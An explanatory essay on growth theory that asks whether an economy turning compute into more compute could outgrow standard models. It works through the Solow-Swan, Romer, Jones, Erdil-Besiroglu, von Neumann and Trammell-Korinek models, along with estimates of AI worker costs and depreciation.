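# Can an economy that turns compute into more compute outgrow the standard models of human economic growth?

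## How standard models explain economic growth

Economic growth is the rise over time in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Statisticians usually measure it as gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and as gross world product for the world. Growth theory, which tries to explain the pace of growth, has dealt almost entirely with economies in which people do the work. People run the machines and think of better ones, and the number of people does not rise simply because a firm invests more. Some economists and AI researchers now ask what would happen if artificial intelligence did that work and its earnings paid for more compute, meaning processing capacity and the hardware that supplies it, such as chips and data centres. A closed compute loop is a cycle in which compute yields resources, the resources go into more compute, and the cycle can itself expand every essential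 input.

Whether such a loop could outgrow human economies depends on what "outgrow" means. Compute might multiply quickly but remain a small part of the economy. Total output might grow quickly but at a constant rate. A much stronger claim is that the growth rate itself would keep rising, and growth in the number of data centres does little to support it. Judging any of these claims requires knowing what existing models imply for an economy of people, and why.

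### Saving and machines

The usual starting point is the model that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan published independently in 1956. It treats the economy as one large factory:

Y = K^α (AL)^(1−α)

Here Y is output per year, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is the number of workers, and A is technology, meaning the know-how that makes each worker more productive. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and economists often set it at about one third. At that value, doubling both capital and workers doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, because the same number of people must run twice as many machines. Economists call this diminishing returns, meaning that each additional unit of an input adds less than the one before when the other inputs stay fixed.

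Capital itself changes according to a second equation:

dK/dt = sY − δK

Society saves and invests a share s of its output, and a share δ of the existing capital wears out each year. If neither technology nor the workforce grows, wear rises in proportion to the capital stock, while output, and therefore investment, rises more slowly. Eventually all investment goes into replacing worn-out capital, and growth stops. Growth continues only if something other than capital keeps expanding. If the workforce grows at a rate n and technology at a rate g, capital and output eventually grow at n + g, and output per worker grows at g.

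The saving rate does not appear in that result, but it does affect the level of income. Once capital and output grow at the same pace, the second equation fixes their ratio at K/Y = s/(n + g + δ). Rearranging the production function gives output per worker as A × (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)), a form that Jones (2021) uses in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, a review of the theory. If α is one third, the exponent is one half, so doubling the saving rate doubles the ratio of capital to output and multiplies output per worker by the square root of two, a one-time gain of about 41%.

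Suppose an economy saves 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, while its workforce grows at 1% and its technology improves at 2%. Its capital is worth two and a half years of output, and its output grows at 3% a year. If saving jumps to 40%, capital grows by 11% and output by about 5.7% in the first year. But capital is now growing faster than the workforce and technology combined, so output growth falls back towards 3% as the capital-output ratio approaches its new level, covering half the remaining distance every 13 years or so. Economists call such a change a level effect, as distinct from a growth effect, which would change the long-run growth rate.

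Output in the Solow-Swan economy grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year, and output per person grows at the rate of technical progress. A common mistake is to describe this as a model of linear growth, or of growth that comes from accumulating capital. The American record looks much like the model. According to Jones, GDP per person in the United States has risen by around 2% a year for 150 years. Compounded, that makes the average American almost twenty times richer, whereas adding 2% of the starting income each year would have made her four times richer. Capital has grown at almost the same rate as output since the 1950s, so in Jones's accounts the ratio of capital to output contributes essentially nothing to growth per person.

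The model's weak point is A, the level of technology. Solow took the growth rates of A and labour as given from outside the model, or "exogenous". David Roodman, who studied very long-run growth for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considers this decisive. He argues in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that Solow in effect assumed the steady growth that his model then delivers. The choice was defensible because it left open a question that nobody could then answer, and the result matched a century of fairly stable growth in industrial countries. But it also implies, oddly, that a society's wealth has no effect on how fast its technology improves, although rich societies plainly spend more on research.

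Removing diminishing returns to capital is one way to generate lasting growth from inside the model. The AK model does this with the equation Y = AK, where A is now a constant and K is everything that investment can increase. Growth then equals sA − δ. In the example economy, capital is worth two and a half years of output, so A is 0.4. Saving 20% of output gives 3% growth, as before, while saving 40% gives 11%, and this time growth does not fall back.

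The exponent on K has to be exactly one. If it is slightly lower, growth from investment eventually fades, and if it is slightly higher, growth accelerates without limit. Jones makes a similar objection to a model by Robert Lucas in which skills take the place of machines. Lucas's model works only if a child whose parents have twice the education also learns twice as much per hour of school, an assumption for which Jones finds "essentially no evidence". It also implies that rising schooling in the twentieth century should have raised growth rates, which did not happen. For physical capital the difficulty is simpler, since machines have needed people. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) classes machines, but not human labour, as an accumulable input, meaning one whose stock a society can raise by investing output. The objection would be weaker in an economy where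 machines could replace workers.

### Where ideas come from

Paul Romer addressed this by adding the production of technology to the model, in a 1990 paper that later brought him a Nobel Prize. He started from the observation that ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else. Making a million workers more productive with computers takes a million computers, but the code for a spreadsheet program, as Jones points out, needs to be invented only once.

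A firm can double a factory's output by building an identical one next to it, with identical machines and workers and the same blueprints. Doubling the physical inputs thus doubles output without any new ideas. If the stock of ideas grows as well, output more than doubles. Production therefore has constant returns to labour and capital, but increasing returns to labour, capital and ideas together.

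In Romer's model researchers add new varieties of product. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, in 1992, described research as a climb up a ladder of quality instead, with each rung raising productivity by the same percentage and making the previous version obsolete. The two models share a central equation, in which S is the number of scientists and θ a constant:

(dA/dt)/A = θS

In this theory, a fixed number of researchers is enough to keep technology growing exponentially forever. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, and a permanent research subsidy raises it permanently.

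We can also test this theory, because the number of researchers has changed. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) divides American investment in research, software and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. This effective number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year. If the equation held, growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of capital and labour, the usual measure of technology) should also have risen 23-fold, but it was stable or falling. Productivity growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. By 2014, maintaining Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density every two years, took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

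Defenders of the original models responded to the aggregate figures by arguing that a growing economy makes more kinds of product, so the extra researchers may be spread across them, with the number working on any one product hardly changing. Bloom and colleagues therefore examined individual cases. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year in crop seeds, and it fell in more than 85% of the listed companies in their sample. There were exceptions: one of their two measures for cotton shows it rising, and cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s. The company data are also rough, since they treat growth in sales or employment as a sign of new ideas. Still, fewer than 5% of the companies had roughly constant research productivity. These results make it hard to defend the original models' assumption that research productivity is constant.

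### Growth that needs more and more researchers

Jones had proposed a repair in 1995. His semi-endogenous model keeps the idea that research drives growth but lets discoveries become harder:

dA/dt = R^λ A^(1−β)

R is research effort. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of discoveries, because some researchers pursue the same ones. The exponent β measures how quickly a given percentage improvement gets harder as technology advances. If β is zero, the model is of the Romer type.

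The long-run growth rate follows in two steps. Divide both sides by A, and the growth rate of technology is R^λ/A^β. For this fraction to stay constant, its top and bottom have to grow at the same rate. If research effort grows at a rate n and technology at g, the top grows at λn and the bottom at βg. Hence

g = λn/β

Bloom and colleagues estimated β for the American economy at 3.4 in their working paper. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports a figure of 3.1 from the version published in 2020. With β at 3.1, λ at 1 and research effort growing by 4% a year, technology improves by about 1.3% a year. Permanently doubling the number of researchers would eventually leave technology about 25% better than it would otherwise have been, but growing no faster. A higher saving rate produces the same kind of one-off gain in the Solow-Swan model.

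These estimates depend considerably on what counts as research input. When Roodman treats it as a flow of goods and adjusts spending for consumer prices rather than researchers' wages, β is 4.0. β also varies between fields, from 0.2 for chips to between 6 and 7 in some estimates for corn and soybeans. Ideas have become harder to find in all of these fields, but in semiconductors the difficulty has risen only slightly for each percentage gain in performance.

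A country can raise the share of its people who do research for a while, but that share cannot exceed one. If growth needs ever more researchers, it therefore ends up depending on population growth. Jones accepts this, but estimates that population growth explains little of past growth. American income per person has grown by 2% a year since the 1950s. He attributes roughly 0.7 percentage points of that to the rising share of people in research, 0.5 to longer schooling, perhaps 0.3 to a better allocation of people and resources, 0.2 to a larger share of the population in work, and the remaining 0.3 to population growth. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the split between research intensity and population rests on an assumed parameter. Every source except population growth has a ceiling. Time in school, for example, is limited by lifespan. Once those sources run out, his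 figures imply growth of about 0.3% a year.

The slowdown can be gradual. With β at 3, technology growth takes 14 years to fall halfway from 2% to a long-run rate of 1%. With β at 0.2, as in the chip industry, it takes about two centuries. A shrinking population would be worse than a stable one, because the stock of ideas would approach a fixed limit and living standards would stagnate as the population dwindled. This holds even in Romer-type models, because as the number of researchers approaches zero, they eventually discover almost nothing.

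### Slower than exponential, exponential and hyperbolic growth

All of these models, and a good many others, fall into place once one asks how the growth rate changes as the economy gets bigger. A simple equation covers the possibilities:

growth rate of Y = c × Y^B

When B is zero, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. When B is negative, growth slows as the economy expands. Linear growth is one example of this, with B equal to minus one, and the Jones model with a fixed number of researchers is another. When B is positive, the growth rate rises with size, and growth is hyperbolic. Suppose three economies all start out at 2% a year. Their successive doublings would take the following numbers of years:

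| Growth | B | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential | −0.5 | 41 | 59 | 83 | 117 |
| Exponential | 0 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.55 | 29 | 20 | 13 | 9 |

The doubling times in the last row shrink so fast that their sum is finite. The formula therefore fits infinitely many doublings into 91 years, at which point output is infinite. No real economy can do this. Roodman takes such an infinity as a sign that the equation omits something that begins to matter at larger scales. That seems sensible, and it doesn't require concluding that the acceleration never happened.

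Hyperbolic growth can be slow for thousands of years before anybody notices it. "Explosive growth" usually means that world output grows by 30% a year or more, so that it doubles in under three years. Growth at a constant 30% a year would therefore be explosive, but exponential rather than hyperbolic. Some authors use "explosive" to mean hyperbolic, which causes a good deal of confusion.

### The long acceleration and its end

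Growth in rich countries looks exponential over the past two centuries, but over a longer period the growth rate has risen. The economist Michael Kremer combined two old ideas to explain this. Following Malthus, he assumed that before modern times population rose to the number that the available technology could feed. He also assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something that everyone can then use, so a larger population produces more inventions. Better technology therefore supports more people, who improve technology faster, and the growth rate of population should be proportional to its size. This corresponds to B = 1 in the equation above.

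The figures that Kremer (1993) compiled in *Population Growth and Technological Change* broadly agree with this. Around 10,000 BC, about 4 million people were alive, and their number grew by 0.0045% a year. In 1700 there were 610 million, growing at 0.33%, and in 1960 about 3 billion, growing at 2%. Over that period, population rose some 750-fold and its growth rate some 450-fold. Kremer also found that, among societies that had no technological contact with one another, those with larger initial populations had faster growth in both technology and population. Even if ideas get harder to find, so that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, the growth rate of population still rises with roughly the two-thirds power of its size.

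Roodman did a similar analysis for output, using estimates of gross world product that rise from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. His model allows for random shocks, so a plague or a lucky invention can shift everything after it by centuries. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the fitted model's projections, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made a similar projection for population and set the date of infinite population at Friday, 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke. The population growth rate peaked eight years after they published and has since halved.

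Economic figures for the Stone Age are not very reliable. Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BC multiplies an estimated population of 4 million by an assumed subsistence income of $400 per person, so for most of history his output series is essentially a population series. The population estimates are partly conjecture, and they are less smooth than the overall trend suggests. In Kremer's table, the world had four times as many people in AD 600 as in 1000 BC, but its population was growing only about a third as fast. Erdil and Besiroglu, who think the accelerating model captures something important, concede that both the data and the fit are open to reasonable debate.

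Economic history may also not follow one smooth curve. Roodman tested his model by fitting it only to data from before each date and then using it to predict output at that date. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above nearly all of the simulated paths, and since 1990 it has been on the low side. This pattern suggests that the industrial revolution broke with the earlier trend rather than continuing it. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier described the same history as a series of exponential phases, each much faster than the last. It seems beyond serious dispute that growth is far faster now than it was in antiquity, but the case for one stable law, with an exponent that could be used to project future growth, is much weaker.

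Nobody disputes that population growth stopped accelerating. As countries grew rich, families began to have fewer children, which demographers call the demographic transition. Kremer had to extend his model to account for this by letting population growth fall once incomes become high. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, and women in high-income countries now have about 1.7 children on average, too few to keep a population stable. Income per person kept growing, but its growth stopped accelerating.

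The semi-endogenous model can explain both why growth accelerated for most of history and why it has since been steady. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, an essay by a colleague of Roodman's, explains how. When ideas get harder to find, even steady exponential growth requires an exponentially growing population, so it is not very surprising that the growth rate has not increased since 1880. The same equations allow faster-than-exponential growth if additional output leads to additional people. For most of history it did, because better harvests kept more children alive, and some of them grew up to improve the plough. In a modern economy, the extra output goes into higher incomes, better machines and longer schooling. Doubling output no longer doubles the number of workers, and in many of the richest countries it may not increase the number.

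## Growth when output can buy more workers

Suppose that a firm could buy workers the way it buys machine tools, by spending part of its earnings on them. The old link between output and the number of workers, which the demographic transition broke, would return in a different form. Erdil and Besiroglu model this case and leave technical progress out of it, so that any growth has to come from accumulation:

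Y = A L^α K^(1−α)

L counts people and AI workers together, since an AI worker can by assumption do any job that a person can. K is all other capital, A is constant, and α is now the exponent on labour, which they set at 0.7. Both stocks grow out of saved output:

dL/dt = s f Y / c − δ₁L

dK/dt = s (1 − f) Y − δ₂K

As before, s is the saving rate. A share f of savings goes into AI workers at c dollars each, and the rest goes into other capital. Each year, a fraction δ₁ of the AI workers and a fraction δ₂ of the other capital wear out.

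The behaviour of this economy becomes clear if one adds up what all its equipment cost, W = cL + K. (People soon make up a negligible part of L, so the sum can ignore them.) Leaving wear aside, growth is fastest when AI workers make up a share α of this total. Putting L = αW/c and K = (1−α)W into the production function gives

Y = A α^α (1−α)^(1−α) c^(−α) × W

Everything in front of W is constant, so we can call it b and write the equation as Y = bW, which is the AK model from the previous section. If everything wears out at the same rate δ, output grows at sb − δ for as long as the assumptions hold. Diminishing returns disappear because twice the money now buys twice the workers as well as twice the machines.

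Erdil and Besiroglu calculate A from the American economy of 2019, in which 180 million workers with $70 trillion of capital produced about $20 trillion of output. They put the price of an AI worker at $15,000. With these figures b is 1.51, so each dollar's worth of workers and machines produces $1.51 of goods a year, and an economy that saves 20% of its output grows by 30% a year before subtracting wear. (This rate, like the others in this section, is continuous, and compounds to 35% over a year.) Output doubles every 2.3 years, which is explosive growth but still exponential.

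At the start, growth would be even faster, because America has plenty of machines and few workers to run them. A year's saving of $4 trillion would buy 267 million AI workers and nearly double output. Growth would then fall back towards 30% as machines became scarce. This assumes that chip makers could deliver $4 trillion worth of chips in a year without raising prices. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they leave out the effect of demand on price.

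### Workers with very little equipment

The figure of 30% also assumes that AI workers can be productive with very little other capital. An American worker uses about $390,000 of capital and produces $111,000 a year. When AI workers cost $15,000 each, the best mix in the model gives each one about $6,400 of other capital, one sixtieth of the American amount, and each still produces $32,000 a year. That may be plausible for a bookkeeper who exists as software, but it is hard to picture for a builder or a nurse.

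If AI workers needed as much equipment as Americans have, a worker and the equipment together would cost $404,000 and produce $111,000. Saving 20% would then give growth of 5.5% a year before wear, and ordinary wear of 5% would offset nearly all of that. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero when inputs must be used in fixed proportions, as in this example, and one in the production function above. Elsewhere in their paper, Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review of American estimates that puts the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.45 to 0.87. Recalculating their example with a value of 0.6, from the same starting point, gives growth of about 14% before wear, less than half of what they found.

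Robots raise the same problem, since AI workers need bodies as well as processors to do physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu leave this cost out, but mention that industrial robots for tasks such as spot welding cost around $100,000. If every AI worker came with such a robot, growth before wear would be 7%. They expect robots to get cheaper as production expands. That is reasonable, but their model doesn't include technical progress.

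Another objection is that people may not be able to keep consuming more of the same goods as output grows. Doubling the population and its tools can plausibly double output, because there are twice as many people to feed and house. But if the additional workers are machines, each person has to consume twice as much, and it may be difficult to keep doing that without inventing new goods. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this, but answer that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents of their country would multiply output many times over with goods that already exist. That would allow several doublings, but not an indefinite number.

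### What an AI worker costs

The $15,000 price is based on Joseph Carlsmith's best guess, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that AI software will use each operation as well as the brain does. Carlsmith's range is wide. At 10^16 operations a second, a worker would cost ten times as much and growth before wear would drop to 6%. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would then be unlikely at the hardware prices of the time.

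For hardware they use Nvidia's H100 chip, which cost about $30,000 in 2023 and performs up to 4 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. They assume that its owner keeps it 40% busy for three years and pays another $30,000 for electricity, and they divide its lifetime output by the total of $60,000. This gives a cost of about $12,500 for one worker for one year, which becomes $15,000 after their rounding. The growth equation, however, needs the price of buying a worker outright. At 40% use, a worker takes up five eighths of a chip, which costs $18,750, and growth before wear is 26%. If the same investment also has to cover three years of electricity, the price is $37,500 and growth is 16%. Using the yearly cost instead of the purchase price therefore matters, but less than the uncertainty about how much computation the brain does.

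Hardware has become cheaper since then. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year, with an uncertainty range of roughly 36% to 66%. Google's TPU v6e is among the best on offer, at 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. In 8-bit arithmetic and at 40% utilization, that comes to about $5,600 per worker. Most buyers pay more, because most spending on chips goes to Nvidia, which has high profit margins.

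Chips also need racks, cooling and a building. The chairman of the manufacturer Foxconn expects a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system to cost up to $47 billion and hold up to 3,557 racks, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That is $13 million per rack with everything included. *GPU Cost per kW_IT*, a compilation of industry figures, lists a rack's speed as 3.6 × 10^18 operations a second. At 40% use, a rack could run 1,440 workers at about $9,000 each. Electricity costs $1.3 billion a year, or only about $250 per worker. For the preceding generation, the GB200, the broker Bernstein estimated $5.9 million per rack with infrastructure, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). At 1.4 × 10^18 operations a second, that is about $10,500 per worker.

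These rack speeds are for 4-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the 8-bit arithmetic used for the H100 figures. In 8-bit arithmetic the racks are at most half as fast, so a Vera Rubin worker would cost $18,000 or more, at least as much as the bare chip did in 2023. Counting operations may also be the wrong way to measure progress. Per operation, Vera Rubin is only slightly cheaper than the GB200, but in early tests with a working language model, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, measured five times the performance per dollar. They tested engineering samples on one model, so the gain may not hold across the economy, but a chip's output clearly depends on more than its peak speed.

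Not all hardware prices are falling. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* reports that Morgan Stanley's estimate for the rack includes $2 million for memory, more than five times the figure for the preceding model. Tom's Hardware puts the rack at $5 million to $7 million. A price between $9,000 and $19,000 per worker seems a fair summary if brain-level software exists and needs no more than Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second.

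### How fast the workers wear out

Erdil and Besiroglu include wear in their equations but then drop it, assuming it is far below 30% a year. If 20% of all equipment wears out each year, however, growth of 30% falls to 10%. Their assumption also conflicts with two of their own notes. In one they give the chip a working life of three years, and in the other they put the rate of wear at about one divided by the lifetime, which makes it 33% a year. In another note they concede that at 30% wear the saving rate would have to double to 40% for growth to remain explosive, but add that some East Asian countries have saved that much.

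The formula in their appendix subtracts the average of the two wear rates, weighted 0.7 for AI workers and 0.3 for machines. This is exact only if both wear out equally fast. Otherwise the economy ends up with more of whatever lasts longer, which softens the loss. In the long run both stocks grow at the same rate g, and the equations then require

(g + δ₁)^α (g + δ₂)^(1−α) = sb

If AI workers last three years and machines depreciate by 5% a year, the appendix formula gives growth of 5.5%, while the exact formula gives about 9%. The next table applies the exact formula to a range of prices, with a saving rate of 20% and electricity left out.

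| Yearly wear | $9,000 per AI worker | $15,000 | $19,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 30% | 26% |
| Chips last six years, machines lose 5% | 30% | 18% | 13% |
| Everything loses 20% | 23% | 10% | 6% |
| Chips last three years, machines lose 5% | 21% | 9% | 5% |

Most of these rates are well above anything rich countries have sustained, and most are below 30%. All of them rest on the generous assumption that workers can manage with very little equipment. With an elasticity of 0.6 and a price of $15,000, the economy could not replace a uniform loss of 20% a year, so it would shrink.

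Which row is right depends on what counts as wear. A chip may fail, or its owner may retire it because a newer one does more with the same electricity and floor space. If performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, the cost of replacing a given amount of computing falls by a third each year, and the chip's resale value should fall at least as fast. This matters to investors, and Wing VC's guide for them, *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, treats useful life and utilisation as the factors that decide whether a rack is profitable. But a model without technical progress has no better chips to replace the old ones, so it should count only physical failure. Counting obsolescence but not the cheaper chips that cause it would understate the loop's growth. The row with six-year chips may therefore be closer to the truth than the one with three-year chips, although Erdil and Besiroglu offer no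 evidence on how long chips physically last.

### Von Neumann's expanding economy

The models so far assume that a dollar of output can become a chip or a building as needed. In reality, producing a good takes particular inputs, and a shortage of one can hold up the rest. John von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), first presented at Princeton in 1932, describes an economy of this kind. Every production process uses up certain quantities of goods and produces others one period later, and the outputs of one period are the inputs of the next. *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* (Peskin 2019) observes that the model has no separate consumers. Workers' food and housing count as inputs to production, and the economy reinvests everything beyond such necessities. The model also needs no separate term for wear, since it treats a one-year-old machine as a different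 good from a new one.

Von Neumann assumed that doubling all the inputs to a process doubles its outputs, and that labour and natural resources can expand without limit. He found that if all goods keep the same proportions to one another, the available technology alone determines how fast the economy can grow, and this growth rate equals the rate of interest. He noted that the rate could be negative, since a set of processes may use up more than it produces.

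An example with two goods, compute and electric power, shows how this works. The numbers are invented:

| Needed as input | To make one unit of compute | To make one unit of power |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Power | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Suppose the economy starts with 70 units of compute and 105 of power. It uses 40 units of compute and 30 of power to make 100 units of compute, and the remaining 30 of compute and 75 of power to make 150 units of power. Both stocks grow by 43% (a factor of 1/0.7), so their proportions stay the same and the economy can repeat the process in the next period. The number 0.7 is the larger of the table's two eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the ratio of inputs to outputs when that ratio is the same for every good. Here it means that 70% of each period's output must be used as input to produce the same amount again.

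Prices imply the same growth rate. If both goods sell at $1 a unit, the inputs for a unit of either cost 70 cents (40 + 30 for compute, 20 + 50 for power). An investor in either good therefore earns 43%, which is why the interest rate matches the growth rate. If the economy had too much power for its compute, the surplus power would be worth nothing until compute caught up.

The growth rate in this economy is high but constant, and growth lasts only as long as every input can expand. Suppose that each unit of compute produced also requires one technician for the period, that there are 1,000 technicians, and that nobody can train more. Starting from 100 units, compute output reaches 850 in the sixth period. In the seventh, the shortage of technicians limits it to 1,000, where it stays. More power stations would not help, and ten times as many technicians would extend growth by only six or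 seven periods. Von Neumann ruled out such shortages by assuming that inputs, including labour, can expand without limit. That assumption was unrealistic for an economy of people, and it would still have to be proved for a closed compute loop.

### Substitutes for a scarce input

Growth need not stop so suddenly if other inputs can partly make up for a scarce one. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic literature revised in September 2025, Trammell and Korinek (2023) consider an economy in which machines can do all the work but the amount of land is fixed. They assume an elasticity of substitution of one between land and everything else, and that natural resources receive 5% of income, which is more than their actual share. Without technical progress, growth in this economy also ends eventually, but that can take a very long time. Output per unit of capital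 falls by half only once the capital stock has grown a million-fold. If capital initially grows 30% a year before depreciation, and depreciation is 20% a year, the capital stock can still expand more than 3,000-fold before growth stops.

A little technical progress is enough to keep such an economy growing. With a resource share of 5%, long-run growth is 20 times the rate of technical progress, so progress of 1% a year produces growth of 20% a year. In the same economy before automation, with a capital share of 33%, the multiple is only about 1.5. The result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. If other inputs are poor substitutes for the fixed one, the fixed input's share of income keeps rising and output stops growing, much as in the example with the technicians.

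Trammell and Korinek also argue that full automation does not require a sharp fall in the price of robots. If a machine can do all human work at some fixed cost, wages in a growing economy eventually rise enough to make it worth building. This seems right, but a machine that is worth building may still be too expensive to drive fast growth. Using the figures for the American economy above, an AI worker priced at up to about $900,000 is at least as good an investment for a firm as ordinary capital. If all equipment wears out at 5% a year and the economy saves 20%, accumulation alone produces growth only when the price is below about $200,000. Between those two prices, firms would replace people with machines, but the economy would still need technical progress to grow.

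### Fast growth and accelerating growth

None of the closed economies discussed so far has a growth rate that rises over time. Trammell and Korinek explain what would make it rise. When machines can replace people completely, output is eventually roughly AK, where A can stand for the number of machines that a machine builds in a year. If A is fixed, growth is exponential. If A improves at a steady rate, the growth rate rises at that rate too, so the number of machines might double one year and triple the next. Trammell and Korinek call this double-exponential growth.

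Double-exponential growth is weaker than hyperbolic growth because output never becomes infinite in finite time, and the acceleration can be modest at first. If output per unit of equipment improves by 1% a year in the economy that grows by 10% after wear, growth rises to about 13.5% after ten years and 17% after twenty. The source of this improvement, and whether automated research could speed it up, are separate questions from accumulation.

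An earlier model produced very fast growth by taking the rate of technological improvement as given. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Robin Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years, other technology improves by 1% a year and the human population grows by 1.5% a year. To be cautious, he also assumed that doubling every input less than doubles output. While computers are too expensive to replace people, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once they are cheap enough to take over human jobs, it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. If people keep some jobs, with a fifth of labour's former weight in production, the doubling time rises to 27 months.

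Hanson's jump has a different cause from the growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. Setting only the fall in computer prices to zero in his equation leaves the economy with machine intelligence growing by 4.3%, as fast as before. Because his model has diminishing returns to everything, accumulation cannot sustain growth, and nearly all of the 45% comes from a continuing fall in computer prices that the model does not explain. Hanson also assumed that equipment never wears out and is ready as soon as someone pays for it. He did account for obsolescence, since buyers who know that computers will be cheaper next year demand a return that covers both the interest and the expected fall in price.

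Hanson tried one variation in which technology improves with production experience instead of at an assumed rate. The results became extremely sensitive to the weight of human labour. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth kept accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate. Hanson preferred the version with assumed progress because it was more conservative. This sensitivity is a good reason not to treat any single growth figure from these models as precise.

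Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would very probably raise growth by a large amount, and that in most cases the share of income going to wages would fall towards zero. They also conclude that growth would accelerate if machines kept becoming more productive. They call the rise in growth robust across models, but it depends on machines being able to replace people throughout production at a low enough cost. They do not estimate how likely that is.

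They also describe a half-closed case that is closer to a compute loop than to a fully automated economy. Suppose that machines can make more machines without human help, but people are still needed to produce consumer goods. Capital then grows quickly. If the output of consumer goods depends on capital with an exponent of one third, a capital stock that grows by 10% a year raises consumption by only 3.3% a year. If machines substitute less well for people in those industries, consumption eventually grows no faster than technology raises the productivity of their workers. Compute could multiply for years in such an economy while households noticed fairly little change.

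The American economy showed no sign of either case as of 2025. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests, such as whether growth is rising, whether information technology makes up a rapidly growing share of the capital stock, and whether capital has begun to replace labour easily in the economy as a whole. One of the two reviewers repeated the tests with data up to 2025, and the results were still negative. There was also little evidence in the supply chains for robots and computers that machines had begun to drive their own expansion. Trammell and Korinek caution that if automated research came first, growth could accelerate with almost no warning in the economic data.

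## How research on chips and software could make growth accelerate

In the closed economies described so far, growth accelerates only if the machines keep improving, and the models take that improvement as given. But if machines can do any job, they can also do research. Better technology then raises output, and the extra output allows more research.

A minimal model of this has three equations:

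Y = A K^γ

dK/dt = sY

dA/dt = (rY)^λ A^(1−β)

K now stands for everything that investment can increase, including AI workers, and γ measures how strongly output responds to K. The third equation comes from Jones's semi-endogenous model, in which ideas get harder to find at a rate set by β, but research effort is now a fixed share r of output instead of a number of people. The equations ignore depreciation.

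Suppose that output, capital and research spending all grow at the same rate g. Capital then adds γg to the growth of output. Technology grows at λg/β, as in Jones's model, and adds that much again. The total is (γ + λ/β)g. If the sum in brackets equals one, capital and technology supply exactly the growth assumed at the start, and growth continues at a constant rate. If it is below one, they supply less and growth slows down. If it is above one, they supply more, so the growth rate keeps rising. The condition for hyperbolic growth is therefore

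γ + λ/β > 1

With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, the estimate for the American economy, λ/β is 0.32 and the threshold for γ is 0.68. In an economy that depends on human labor, γ is capital's exponent of about one third, well below the threshold. If machines can do everything, doubling them doubles output, so γ is 1. Growth can also accelerate without full automation, provided that people, land and other inputs that investment cannot increase have a combined weight of up to 0.32 in production and other inputs substitute for them reasonably well.

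Historical data on research effort and productivity determine only the ratio λ/β, so it doesn't matter here how much of the difficulty comes from duplicated work rather than from ideas running out. Roodman's alternative β of 4.0 would raise the threshold for γ to 0.75.

### How soon the formula reaches infinity

Being above the threshold says little about speed. Once growth in this model has settled into its long-run pattern, dY/dt is proportional to Y^c, with

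c − 1 = (γ + λ/β − 1) / (γ + 1/β)

If machines can do everything, c is 1.24. If γ is 0.7, just above the threshold, c is only 1.02.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how to find the date at which such a formula reaches infinity. The time needed for each small gain is the size of the gain divided by the current speed, and adding up these times gives the total. If dY/dt is proportional to Y^c, the total is 1/((c − 1)g), where g is today's growth rate. If c is 1.3 and g is 30%, output reaches infinity in 11 years. Growth reaches 60% a year after five and a half years, when output has grown tenfold, and 300% after ten years, when output is about 2,000 times its starting level. With the same exponent but 3% initial growth, reaching infinity takes 111 years.

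The exponent matters as much as the starting growth rate. Starting from 30% growth, the fully automated economy reaches infinity in about 14 years, while the economy with γ at 0.7 takes 150 years. In theory, both growth rates rise without limit, but the acceleration in the second economy would be too slow to notice for a generation.

No real economy could follow the formula to the end, and Ord identifies a reason that applies well before any physical limit on output. Each round of the feedback loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time, because somebody has to design a better chip, make it and put it to use before it can help design the next one. If the generation time has any minimum, however short, only a finite number of rounds can take place before a given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite.

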